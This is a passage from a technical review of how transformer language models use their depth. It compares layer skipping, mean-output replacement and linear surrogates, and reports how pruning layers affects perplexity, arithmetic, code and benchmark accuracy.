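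Whether a component is compensating for another or duplicating its work can also depend on the text. Earlier research identified "name mover" heads, which copy a name from earlier in a sentence, and "backup" heads, which take over when the name movers are removed. Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads also copy names on ordinary text. They suggest that the stream holds a draft prediction and many layers correct its remaining errors, so a later head does the task only if an earlier one has not. However, they note that the model does not seem to compensate for removing heads that attend to the previous token or continue a repeated sequence.

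*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared layer updates on about 100,000 tokens and found that neighbouring layers partly undo each other even when the model is undamaged. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, a layer's update tends to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine typically between −0.15 and −0.3. If two updates are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. Feed-forward sub-layers seem to do most of the cancelling.

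When Patrawala and colleagues enlarged or shrank a layer's update before it reached the next layer, the strength of the correction changed almost in proportion. When they removed the update completely, the next layer sometimes added a vector in the same direction as the missing update, especially early in the network. They warn that complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that a separate mechanism may be responsible.

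Such corrections reduce the damage from skipping a layer, because the skip removes both the layer's update and much of the later correction. They can't explain robustness in general, though, because GPT-2 tolerates skipping well without showing this pattern.

The experiment changes the stream along only one direction for each token, so the near-proportional response doesn't establish that the next layer is linear. Patrawala and colleagues also approximated the next layer by its matrix of derivatives. This approximation often removed about as much as the earlier layer had added along the main directions of its update, while it reinforced others by about half. That matrix describes the layer near one token's vector, but a linear surrogate has to use the same matrix for every token.

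### Depth that training leaves under-used

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, asked whether deeper models do more complex computations or spread the same ones over more layers. They ran most of their tests on Llama 3.1 70B with ten school mathematics problems. Around the middle of the network, the layers' updates became much smaller relative to the residual stream, and grew again only in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers added, but it affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did.

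Csordás and colleagues then skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping most layers in the second half had little effect. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction of the next token and computes little that the model can reuse. These layers are under-used in the sense that they don't build on one another, but they are not dispensable, because the current prediction depends on them.

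Models did not seem to use more depth on harder problems. For each problem, Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question, although they had only 20 examples at each level. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters under-use their depth, including versions trained to follow instructions or to reason at length, and calls for better-validated measures of depth use. But small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps of a calculation, so the architecture doesn't force a model to use the same depth for every problem.

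They also fitted linear maps from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the 14-billion-parameter version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which they take as a sign that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. This evidence is weaker than the skipping results because, as with the linearity score, the components with the most variance dominate the error. A new computation in the larger model that added little variance would hardly affect the match.

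One proposed cause of under-used depth is that the stream grows as layers add to it. Each sub-layer reads a normalised vector, so at the start of training all updates have about the same length. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works out the consequence. If $L$ updates $u_1,\dots,u_L$ have length 1 and unrelated directions, the expected squared length of their sum is

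$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \sum_{l=1}^{L}u_l\Big\rVert^2 = L .$$

After $L$ updates, the next update is then only $1/\sqrt L$ as long as the stream, or a tenth as long after 100 updates. An update that small is enough by itself to produce a linearity score of about 0.99. Trained models can counteract this by producing longer updates in later layers, but most training penalizes large weights, which discourages longer updates.

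Sun and co-authors (not the group behind the painters experiments) named the declining contribution of deep layers the "curse of depth" in 2025. Their remedy, as described in *IMU-1* (2026), is to multiply the normalised vector at layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt l$, which should give deep layers a more equal share of the output. Under the simple model above, however, the scaling would at first reduce their share. If updates shrink in proportion to their inputs, the stream's squared length before layer 100 is $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{99}$, or about 5.2. The hundredth update would then be about 4% as long as the stream, compared with 10% without the scaling. Training could reverse this by increasing the weights of deep layers.

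*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that the scaling did not increase the use of later layers in its experiments, and seemed to concentrate computation earlier. Models that started with fewer layers and gained more during training did use their later layers more, at both 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. How much depth a model uses therefore depends partly on how it was trained.

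Results from 2026 support the view that the problem exists but differ on how serious it is. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained models with 12 to 32 layers, keeping the other settings fixed, and found that individual layers were less useful and more redundant in the deeper models. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a different architecture, standard models with normalisation before each sub-layer improved with depth up to 256 layers and got worse only at 512. Models with the $1/\sqrt l$ scaling got worse beyond 96. Adding layers can therefore help well beyond the depth of most current language models, even if each one contributes little.

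*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) may reconcile these findings. It reports that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, and suggests that many similar layers reduce error by averaging, as repeated measurements do. If part of the loss is $c/L$, where $L$ is the number of layers, that part would be only about 3% larger in a model trained with 31 layers instead of 32. Every layer would be useful, but none would be indispensable. The layers could all be strongly nonlinear, because averaging reduces error whether or not the averaged functions are linear.

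### Skipping, mean output and linear surrogate compared

To find out whether a linear surrogate does useful work, a researcher can compare it, on the same text, with skipping the layer and with using the layer's mean output. If $\Delta$ is the rise in average loss in each case, the comparison gives

$$\text{recovered share} = 1-\frac{\Delta_{\text{surrogate}}}{\min(\Delta_{\text{skip}},\,\Delta_{\text{mean}})} .$$

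This measure is the counterpart of the update fit, but uses the model's loss instead of squared error. A value near 1 means the surrogate supplies nearly everything from the layer that the predictions depend on. If skipping the layer raises the loss no more than using the surrogate does, the value is zero or negative, and the surrogate's success is not evidence of linear computation. If skipping the layer raises the loss a lot but replacing its output with the mean raises it only a little, the model relies on a constant from the layer, which also isn't evidence of how the layer treats different tokens.

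When later layers fully compensate for a missing layer, skipping it does not hurt the model's performance, so the test cannot distinguish a linear layer from a strongly nonlinear one. Holding the later layers' updates at their recorded values would prevent this compensation, but the measurement would then miss any effect that the layer normally has through them.

Razzhigaev and colleagues pruned language models starting with the layers that had the highest linearity scores, and compared removing those layers with replacing them by linear maps. Perplexity rose less with replacement. However, they trained the maps further to match the original model's layer outputs and gave the models with removed layers no such training, so the advantage may come partly from the extra training. They did not test replacing layers with their mean output. Their selection rule also favours layers with small updates,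 which the model may be able to skip with little harm anyway.

Cannistraci, Antonelli and colleagues (2024) make a fairer comparison in *TOAST*, using vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as language models process tokens. They replaced layers with either the identity, which is equivalent to skipping them, or a linear map fitted on 500 images. In both cases, they then trained a new linear classifier on the altered network's output. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories. Layers are counted from 0.

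| Model | Layer replaced | Original | Skipped | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 1 | 73.9 | 64.0 | 62.3 |
| DeiT-S | 3 | 73.9 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| DeiT-S | 11 (last) | 73.9 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| DINO-B | 1 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 73.4 |
| DINO-B | 6 | 74.5 | 28.8 | 73.0 |
| ViT-L | 4 | 78.6 | 77.3 | 78.4 |
| ViT-L | 23 (last) | 78.6 | 78.3 | 78.2 |

Layer 6 of DINO-B is the clearest case of a surrogate making up for a missing layer. Skipping the layer lowers accuracy by almost 46 points, and the linear map recovers 97% of that drop. Without a comparison that replaces the layer with its mean output, it isn't clear how much of this recovery requires a map that responds to the input. A few constant values were enough to restore Llama 2 7B's performance after its massive activations were removed, and constants could also explain some of the recovery here.

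Replacing layer 1 of DeiT-S with a linear map gives worse predictions than skipping the layer. Fitting the map on 4,000 images did not make it competitive, so the small sample isn't the whole explanation. The map's squared error on the fitting data can't be larger than the error from skipping, so this is another case where a closer fit led to worse predictions.

The near-ties in the last layers are much less informative than they look. A linear map followed by a linear classifier is itself a linear classifier, except for the normalisation between them. A new classifier trained without the last layer can therefore learn almost anything the map would have added. Skipping the layer and replacing it with a linear map should give about the same score, even if the layer is strongly nonlinear. The result does show that the categories are about as easy to separate before the last layer as after it.

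Cannistraci and colleagues also tried small nonlinear networks as replacements in ViT-L and found that they rarely beat the linear maps. For layer 21, a plain two-layer network reached 72.7%, compared with 77.2% for the linear map and 77.0% for skipping the layer. They take this as evidence that a linear map is usually sufficient. But they trained the networks for only 300 steps on 500 images, and a network that scores lower than skipping the layer has probably not learned its task. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out a nonlinear part of the layer that is worth reproducing.

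For language models, the closest available comparison is Salfati's test on the last layer of Mistral 7B. Skipping the feed-forward part raises average loss by about 0.24, replacing that part with its mean output raises it by about 0.34, and replacing the whole layer with a linear map raises it by about 0.14. If skipping the whole layer raised the loss as much as skipping its feed-forward part, the linear map would recover about 0.4 of that increase.

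The three versions are not fully comparable, because only the linear map also replaces attention. Skipping attention as well would probably do more damage, which would increase the share the map recovers. But Patrawala and colleagues found that feed-forward sub-layers partly cancel the attention output just before them, so removing both could do less damage than removing one. The last layer still has an advantage for this test, because no later layer can compensate for the damage. Apart from the effect of the final normalisation, any recovery therefore comes from the map itself.

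## Dependence on the text, the task and the score

A linear surrogate that recovers most of what a layer contributes on Wikipedia text may recover much less on arithmetic or code. Whether a layer is replaceable therefore depends on the text, the measure of damage and how much damage is acceptable. Let $M$ be the original model, $M'$ the model with the layer replaced, and $d(M,x)$ the model's error on an example $x$, such as the loss on a token or a wrong answer to a question. The layer is replaceable on examples from a distribution $D$, within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

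$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[d(M',x)-d(M,x)\big]\le\varepsilon .$$

Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Skip-It?*, similarly define redundancy relative to a task, for models that process images and text. They call a layer functionally redundant if the best possible prediction of the answer from its output is close to the best possible prediction from its input. They prove that a layer is redundant in this sense if it changes the direction of the vectors only slightly and the best prediction changes smoothly. If the average cosine distance between input and output is below $\varepsilon/2$, the average squared difference between the two predictions is below $2(\alpha^2+\beta^2)\varepsilon$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ limit how fast the best prediction can change with each vector. With $\alpha=\beta=10$ and an average cosine distance just below 0.005, this limit is 4, which guarantees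 nothing because the squared difference between two probability distributions is never more than 2.

The definition also assumes an ideal predictor, which a language model doesn't have. If a layer adds 7 and 5, its input already contains both numbers, so an ideal predictor could work out the sum without the layer. The layer would then count as redundant even if no later layer could add. Comparing $M$ with $M'$ avoids this problem because the altered model $M'$ can use only its remaining layers.

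### Rare computations in an average

Replacing a layer can barely change perplexity and still make a model fail at a task. Suppose the layer matters only for writing the results of calculations, which make up 1% of the tokens in a text, and replacing it lowers the probability of the correct result from 0.95 to 0.35. The loss on those tokens rises by $\ln(0.95/0.35)$, or 1.0, so the average loss rises by 0.01 and perplexity by 1%, for example from 10 to 10.1. But a solution may need five calculations in a row. If the model samples each result independently, the probability of getting all five right falls from $0.95^5 = 0.77$ to $0.35^5 = 0.005$.

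The same damage could go undetected on encyclopedia articles. If only one token in 10,000 is the result of a calculation, perplexity rises by 0.01%, which is too small to detect in a sample of a few thousand tokens. Replacing a different layer could add 0.1 to the loss on every token, which raises perplexity by 10.5% but may leave most of the model's top predictions unchanged. The layer with the smaller effect on perplexity matters more for mathematics.

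An average depends on both the share of tokens affected and the size of the effect on each. On GPT-2 Medium, Balogh measured a median change in loss of 0.003 and a 95th percentile of 0.45. These changes are skewed in the same way as those in the example, but less extremely. The measurements don't show whether the affected tokens matter for any particular task.

### Perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy

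Which layers look redundant can also depend on the measure. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, removed seven or nine layers from Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B without retraining the models. They used 64 examples to choose layers whose removal kept perplexity low on C4, a collection of web text, and another 64 to choose layers whose removal kept the model's preference for correct answers strong on a set of commonsense questions. They then measured perplexity on three collections of text and accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows some results for the simplest selection method, which scores each layer by removing it alone.

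| Model | Layers removed | Chosen by | Average perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | | 10.3 | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | Perplexity | 21.0 | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | Correct answers | 166 | 62.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | | 15.6 | 74.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9 | Perplexity | 32.4 | 54.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9 | Correct answers | 54,071 | 53.3% |

The two versions of Qwen3 with nine layers removed have almost the same accuracy, but their perplexities differ by a factor of more than 1,600. The version with a perplexity of 54,071 can hardly predict text, but it can still answer some questions because a multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model gives the highest probability. If the damage divides every option's probability by a thousand, the options stay in the same order while perplexity rises greatly.

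Both versions also lose more than half of their accuracy advantage over guessing, which would average 37.5% on these six benchmarks.

The two criteria also select different layers. Perplexity mostly selects a continuous stretch of middle and later layers, while the commonsense questions select layers that are more spread out. Kim and colleagues conclude that a layer's redundancy depends on the objective and data used to measure it. Their experiment can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, because the perplexity criterion always used web text and the answer criterion always used questions. Other pairings, such as perplexity measured on the question texts, would show which one changes the selection.

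The change of criterion mattered much less for accuracy. Kim and colleagues compared the criteria under seven selection methods in each model, for both numbers of removed layers. Choosing layers by correct answers gave higher accuracy in 25 of the 42 comparisons, but in only one of seven when removing seven layers from Qwen3. The largest difference was 5.8 points, while selection methods using the same criterion differed by up to 7.5 points. With one random seed and 64 examples, many of the smaller differences could be noise. The results are strong evidence that the criterion changes which layers look redundant, but weak evidence that measuring on the right task finds layers the model can do without on that task.

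### Choosing an answer and writing one

The choice of score can change which layers appear important, even when the questions stay the same. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU in three ways. Two scores used the probabilities the model assigned to given text, and the third required the model to write out its answer. Only removing the earliest layers caused large drops in the probability scores, but removing middle or deep layers also caused large drops when the model had to write its answer.

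Song and colleagues infer that likelihood scores hide the role of deeper layers in reasoning and long-range coherence. The MMLU comparison alone doesn't establish that, because to write an answer the model also has to follow the instructions, put the answer in a form the scoring program recognises, and stop at the right point. A layer that supports any of these would seem important in the written test even if it contributed nothing to reasoning. The two scores also have different lowest values, since a model that guesses among four options scores about 25%, whereas one that writes unusable text scores zero.

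Comparing tasks within one model gives more direct evidence. When Llama 3.1 8B had to find the value stored with a given key, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by as much as 0.8, while removing later layers had almost no effect. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, removing some middle layers also caused sharp drops. The location of the most sensitive layers isn't settled, though. Song and colleagues place them in the middle and deep parts of Llama when the prompt contains eight worked examples, but in the shallow and middle parts in another test with step-by-step prompting.

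Removing layer 6, 23 or 35 from Qwen3-8B sharply lowered its GSM8K score. Garcia found that skipping layer 6 or the last layer (layer 35, counting from 0) also raises perplexity by about 70% or more. Those two layers therefore matter for ordinary text too, and only layer 23 might matter mainly for mathematics. Measuring perplexity and GSM8K accuracy after the same removals would settle this.

### Classification and generation after retraining

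In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested whether retraining closes the gap between choosing answers and writing them. They removed about a quarter of the layers from four models tuned to follow instructions. They then trained each pruned model on answers that its unpruned version had written to a large set of prompts, adjusting small added matrices instead of all the weights. This restored more performance than training on the answers that came with the prompts.

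The table shows how much of its original score each model kept when the replaced layers were chosen by their Block Influence scores and the training prompts came from Dolci, a collection of about 90,000 instructions. "Classification" is the average over seven multiple-choice tests. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test writing short programs, and XSUM tests summarization.

| Model | Classification | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM |
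|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.9% | 25.9% | 38.9% | 29.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 75.8% | 63.4% | 39.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80.5% | 32.9% | 28.3% | 39.8% | 86.1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 82.1% | 39.5% | 50.9% | 71.5% | 6.6% |

The pruned Llama kept about 90% of its classification score but an average of only 63.4% of its score on the four tests that require written output. Part of this gap comes from guessing. A model that guessed every answer would still keep about 52% of Llama's classification score, because some of the tests have only two options and the unpruned model is far from perfect on others. On OpenBookQA, a science quiz with four options, the pruned Llama scores 26%, which is about the level of guessing but still 77% of the original score. Subtracting the guessing score from both models' accuracy on each classification test lowers the average share kept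 from 90% to about 76% and narrows the gap with the written tests from 27 points to about 12.

Shrestha and colleagues suggest that summarisation tolerates the loss of layers better than mathematics or code because it depends less on specialised abilities. Gemma and Qwen fit this pattern. Llama fits it only for code, since it kept about as much of its score on mathematics (GSM8K) as on summarisation (XSUM). Mistral goes against it, keeping 71.5% of its score on code (MBPP+) but only 6.6% on XSUM. Mistral's XSUM scores were very low with every selection method and training set tested, so some of the loss may come from how it formats or ends a summary. Which tasks best tolerate the loss of layers therefore seems to depend on the model.

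They also retrained the pruned models on the kind of task they were testing. They had the unpruned models each generate eight answers to every problem in the GSM8K training set, then trained all the weights of the pruned models on these answers. Llama, with eight of its 32 layers removed, improved from 0.9% to at most 51.5% on the test problems, compared with 79.3% for the unpruned model. Qwen reached 65.2% against 89.4%, and Mistral 11.3% against 46.1%.

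The authors regard this as a favourable setting for recovery, but it wasn't the best one for every model. Llama reached 60.1% on GSM8K after the training on Dolci, which used less compute, even though Dolci is a general collection. Mistral, with seven layers removed, reached 28.5% after a further stage of reinforcement learning. So 51.5% and 11.3% are not limits on what the pruned models can learn, and the authors don't claim that full recovery is impossible.

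More training did not solve the problem in one model that Shrestha and colleagues examined, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth. Its developers removed half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and then trained the smaller model on about 94 billion tokens. After further training on Dolci, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half of the unpruned model's score. Shrestha and colleagues treat this result only as suggestive, because the model differs from the other pruned models in so many ways. Its developers report better results after additional training in mathematics, code and following instructions.

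### Arithmetic and brackets

A long answer can fail because a small chance of error at each token adds up. If every token had a 0.5% chance of spoiling a solution, only 37% of 200-token solutions would survive. A low GSM8K score therefore doesn't show whether a layer did a particular computation or merely made each token slightly more reliable. Shrestha and colleagues separated these possibilities with 200 arithmetic questions that had single-digit answers, such as "(7 + 5) − 6". They checked only whether the model gave the correct digit the highest probability among the ten digits.

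Removing one layer near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B greatly lowered its arithmetic accuracy and the probability it gave to the correct digit. The model had to produce only one token, so errors accumulating over a long answer can't explain these drops. The layers that mattered for arithmetic were also roughly those whose removal lowered Llama's GSM8K score. Qwen 2.5 often failed at arithmetic after deeper layers were removed, so the position of the important layers varies between models.

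With a quarter of the layers missing, average accuracy on the arithmetic test fell to 29%, and retraining recovered only part of the loss. Llama was the least affected, dropping from 60% to 50%. On 200 questions, 60% accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a 10-point difference is suggestive but imprecise. In the Minitron comparison, Llama 3.1 8B scored 58% and fell to 13% with half its layers missing, barely above the 10% expected from guessing a digit.

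One of the written solutions shows how such errors spread. A pruned model correctly worked out that Gary had 32 chickens, but then multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364 instead of 192. It then multiplied 364 by 7 and got 2,448 instead of 2,548. The explanation was fluent, and every step followed the right plan.

Shrestha and colleagues found that repetitive or rambling text didn't explain the failures in general. Qwen's and Llama's text showed little extra repetition near the layers where their scores fell most. By contrast, with layer 24 removed, Mistral kept writing after it had given a valid answer, but its task scores didn't fall. Fluency is therefore a poor guide to whether a missing layer matters for the task.

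Code gives an even clearer example of a rare token with large consequences. Removing layer 23 of Qwen 2.5 sharply increased the number of programs with unmatched brackets. In one program, a pruned model wrote `arr[n - 1 - i)`, which closes a square bracket with a round one. That single character stops the program from running, although the rest of the line is right, and it would barely change the average loss over a page of code. Retrained models still produced unmatched brackets and undefined variables, more often on MBPP+ than on HumanEval+, where the prompt supplies the first line of the function.

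These tests show that some middle layers matter for short, exact computations, but they don't show that removing those layers is harmless on other text. Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers and tested the models on GSM8K, HumanEval+ and XSUM, but did not measure perplexity for the same removals. Garcia found that skipping layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B raises perplexity on Wikipedia by 9.2%, which is already noticeable. To show that perplexity misses an important computation, researchers would need to find a layer whose removal barely changes perplexity but ruins arithmetic.

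### How stable the linear fit is across texts

The linear fit changes much less from text to text than these results might suggest. Whipp repeated the fits for all 36 feed-forward sub-layers on *Moby-Dick* and on *Amusements in Mathematics*, a collection of puzzles by Henry Dudeney, using about 15,000 tokens from each, as with Wikipedia. For each model, Whipp then correlated the twelve R² values from each new text with those from Wikipedia.

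| Model | *Moby-Dick* | *Amusements in Mathematics* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| llama-160m | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The average change in R² was between 0.03 and 0.07, and the largest change in any sub-layer was about 0.20. So a sub-layer that is hard to fit with a linear map on encyclopedia articles is usually hard to fit on a nineteenth-century novel too. This is good evidence that Whipp's profiles are not just a result of Wikipedia's style.

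A few very large activations may explain some of this agreement. In GPT-2 they appear at the first token whatever the text, so a sub-layer whose R² comes mostly from reproducing them, as layer 2's probably does, should score near 1 on any text. But the average change was small across all the sub-layers, including many without such a dominant direction, so the large activations can't explain all of the agreement.

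Whipp fitted a new linear map on each text, so the correlations don't show that one map works on all three. For example, the line $y=x$ fits the function $|x|$ perfectly on inputs between 0 and 1, and the line $y=-x$ fits it perfectly on inputs between −1 and 0. Both fits have an R² of 1, but the first line has an R² of −15 on the second set of inputs. Fitting a map on Wikipedia and scoring it on the novel and the puzzles would test whether this happens in a transformer.

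Balogh provides some evidence that the damage from replacing layers depends on the text. Balogh replaced the feed-forward parts of layers 10 to 13 in GPT-2 Medium with linear maps fitted on Wikipedia text. Before any retraining, perplexity rose by 17.9% on Wikipedia text and by 36.7% on LAMBADA, a collection of passages from fiction. Average loss rose almost twice as much on the fiction. The maps may have fitted the fiction less well, or errors of the same size may have mattered more there. Testing maps fitted on LAMBADA itself would separate these explanations. Balogh also replaced four layers at once, and replacing earlier layers changes the inputs to later ones even when the text stays the same.

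When Whipp replaced single layers, the rise in perplexity differed more between Wikipedia and *Moby-Dick* than the fit did. Replacing layer 0 of llama-160m raised perplexity by 76 points on Wikipedia and 72 on *Moby-Dick*. For layer 3 the rise was 40 points on Wikipedia and 57 on *Moby-Dick*, and for layer 2 of Pythia it was 56 and 31. The models start from different perplexities on the two texts, so these numbers can't be compared exactly, but a similar R² clearly doesn't guarantee a similar rise in perplexity.

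None of this covers code or worked calculations. A book of puzzles is mostly English prose, even though it contains numbers and logical language, so its perplexity, which averages over all tokens, mainly reflects how well the model predicts prose. Whipp lists source code among the texts still to be tested.

### Words that need the nonlinear layer

Balogh's comparison across texts gave a very different result, because it concerned individual words instead of whole layers. Balogh replaced the feed-forward part of layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium with a linear map and found 221 tokens in one part of the Wikipedia collection whose average loss rose by more than 0.05 over at least ten occurrences. Balogh then looked for the same tokens in other Wikipedia articles and in LAMBADA.

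| | Other Wikipedia articles | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Listed tokens found | 149 | 100 |
| Still above 0.05 | 47 (31.5%) | 22 (22.0%) |
| Correlation with first result | 0.041 | −0.062 |

Of the 149 tokens in the other Wikipedia articles, 40 had a lower loss with the linear map than with the full sub-layer. The linear map raised the loss for "side" by an average of 0.42 in those articles but only 0.08 in LAMBADA. Balogh takes this as further evidence that the need for nonlinear computation depends on the context rather than the word.

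A list like this would be useless for deciding when to run the full sub-layer. The broader conclusion is less certain, because the averages are noisy. If the change in loss for one occurrence of a word had a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of ten occurrences would have a standard error of about 0.09, nearly twice the threshold for the list. Many words would then have entered the list by chance and fallen below the threshold in the next text. Choosing only words with large increases also lowers the correlation, because it leaves out the contrast with ordinary words. Balogh doesn't report what share of all words exceeds 0.05 in the second text, so it isn't clear whether 31.5% is better than chance.

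Balogh's results with gates also weaken the case against words as predictors. At the last layer, a gate given only the type of token scored 60.7%, almost the same as the 60.9% for a gate given the whole input vector.

Whipp's stable profiles and Balogh's unstable words are compatible, because a layer's overall error can stay steady while the words on which it matters change. Suppose a linear map explains 60% of a sub-layer's variance in both a novel and an encyclopedia. The other 40% could come mostly from one group of words in the novel and from another in the encyclopedia. Even the same word could need nonlinear processing in one sentence and not in the next. The preprints also use different measures, since Whipp's R² measures errors in the sub-layer's output, whereas Balogh's list records their effect on predictions.

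This also explains why a stable R² is weak evidence that a map will work on a specialised task. The map may miss the same share of variance on a novel and on arithmetic, but in arithmetic the missing part could determine which digit the model predicts next.

### From removed layers to linear surrogates

Most of the evidence about tasks comes from removing layers, not from replacing them with linear maps. Shrestha, Song, Kim and their colleagues all removed whole layers. Whipp and Balogh used linear surrogates but judged them by fit and perplexity, and did not test reasoning or code.

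A linear surrogate could do much better on arithmetic than removing the layer. Removing a whole layer also removes its attention, which may bring the numbers in a question to the position where the answer will appear. Replacing only the feed-forward part with a linear map would keep that attention. The map could also pass on a result that an earlier layer had computed, or supply a constant that later layers need. The damage in Shrestha's arithmetic test therefore doesn't show that the removed middle layers did anything nonlinear.

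A linear surrogate could also do more damage than removing the layer. Its matrix is fitted to a particular set of text, so if arithmetic prompts produce vectors unlike those in that set, the surrogate may add a large wrong update, whereas removing the layer adds nothing. Simplified models of networks can fail in this way on inputs unlike those used to build them. The damage from removing layers is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the damage from replacing them with linear surrogates.

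One test would be to replace only the feed-forward parts, one at a time, of the layers in Llama 3.1 8B whose removal harms arithmetic most. For each part, the researcher would fit one linear map on ordinary text and another on arithmetic questions, then compare both on new arithmetic questions with skipping the part and with using its mean output. If only the map fitted on arithmetic preserved accuracy, the part could be close to linear within each kind of text but need a different matrix for each. If neither map helped and skipping the part did serious harm, the arithmetic would depend on something in the part that the linear maps failed to capture.

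## Replacing several layers at once

A surrogate for a single layer receives the same inputs as the original layer, because nothing before it has changed, but when a researcher replaces two layers, the later surrogate receives vectors that the original model never produced. If each middle layer were close to one fixed linear map on every input it might receive, a run of them would be close to the product of those maps, and a researcher could replace many together with little loss in performance. A layer that looks linear only on vectors from the intact model would fail this test. Redundancy is also less able to mask the surrogates' errors, because fewer intact layers remain to compensate.

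### How an error grows along a run of layers

Let $x_l$ be the residual stream after layer $l$ in the original model, $f_l$ the layer's update, and $s_l(x)=xA_l+b_l$ the linear map that replaces $f_l$, fitted on the original model's vectors. When the map receives the same input as the original layer, $x_{l-1}$, its error is $\varepsilon_l = s_l(x_{l-1})-f_l(x_{l-1})$.

The stream leaves the first surrogate with the error $e_1=\varepsilon_1$. The second surrogate receives $x_1+e_1$ instead of $x_1$. Since it is linear, its output shifts by $e_1A_2$, and the residual connection carries $e_1$ forward as well. The second surrogate then adds its own error, and the same happens at every later surrogate in the run:

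$$e_l = e_{l-1}(I+A_l)+\varepsilon_l .$$

Eight errors of equal length add up to an error 2.8 times as long as one of them if they are unrelated, and eight times as long if they point in the same direction. Each linear map can also magnify the error from the maps before it. If each one stretches that error by 10%, the error from the first of eight consecutive maps almost doubles by the end of the last.

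An intact layer treats an inherited error differently from a linear surrogate because it can respond nonlinearly. The function $\max(0,x)$ again serves as an example, this time as a layer's update. The surrogate $y=x$ fits it perfectly on the inputs 0, 1 and 2. If earlier replacements lower every input by 1, the layer would add 0, 0 and 1, but the surrogate adds −1, 0 and 1. Its R² against the layer falls from 1 to −0.5. At the lowest input, the intact layer would pass on an error of 1, while the surrogate passes on an error of 2.

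Replacing enough layers at once would damage the model even if each layer were nearly linear. The important measurements are therefore how fast the damage grows as more layers are replaced, and how it compares with the damage from skipping the same layers.

### Five whole layers in sequence

Salfati replaced whole layers one after another with linear maps. Over five replacements, the update fit fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151. Salfati attributes this to errors adding up through the residual connections, and to each replacement shifting the inputs of later layers, which makes later fits worse.

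The preprint doesn't clearly name the model used for this test, but GPT-2 seems more likely than Mistral 7B because its fit is about 0.95 at every depth. GPT-2's perplexity started at 47, so the rise would add about 1.4 to the average loss. If the model was Mistral, which started at 11.3, the rise would add about 2.7, and the fall in fit would be harder to interpret. The unaltered Mistral has a fit of 0.93 at the last layer and 0.64 at layer 25, so replacing layers from the last one backwards would show a decline even if replacing one layer didn't affect the fit of the others.

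The preprint also doesn't report how much skipping the same five layers would hurt the model. The maps may have been much better than skipping the layers and still much worse than the layers themselves. Replacing the layers also removed the attention in all five, which would do some damage by itself.

Salfati concludes that the failure is a structural property of the residual stream, and advises against replacing more than one block this way. But part of the failure may come from fitting each layer separately. Several whole-layer surrogates in a row are equivalent to one matrix and one constant, which a researcher can fit directly to the output of the last replaced layer. On the fitting data, the squared error of this direct fit can't be larger than that of the separate maps applied in sequence.

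### Twelve feed-forward sub-layers in GPT-2 Medium

Balogh replaced only the feed-forward sub-layers and left attention in place at every layer. Replacing the sub-layers in layers 4 to 15 all at once, without retraining, raised perplexity by 246%. Replacing any one of them alone raises it by between 1.6% and 2.5%. If the increases in average loss had simply added up, the twelve replacements would have raised perplexity by between 21% and 34%. Replacing the sub-layers in layers 10 to 13 together raised perplexity by 17.9%, while the same sum gives 7% to 10%. The evaluation texts differed somewhat, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap for twelve layers.

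The increase in loss beyond the sum of the separate effects is good evidence that the replacements interfere with one another, though it doesn't show how. The linear maps may fit badly because replacing earlier layers shifts their inputs. Their errors may also point in similar directions and reinforce each other. Or the original sub-layers may partly duplicate each other's work.

In a second experiment, Balogh replaced the sub-layers one at a time, from the centre outwards, and trained the rest of the model for 50 steps after each replacement. The linear matrices stayed fixed. After the twelfth replacement, Balogh trained the model for another 200 steps.

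| Sub-layers replaced | Last one added | Perplexity after retraining | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 27.17 | |
| 1 | Layer 12 | 24.79 | −8.8% |
| 2 | Layer 11 | 24.65 | −9.3% |
| 4 | Layer 10 | 25.97 | −4.4% |
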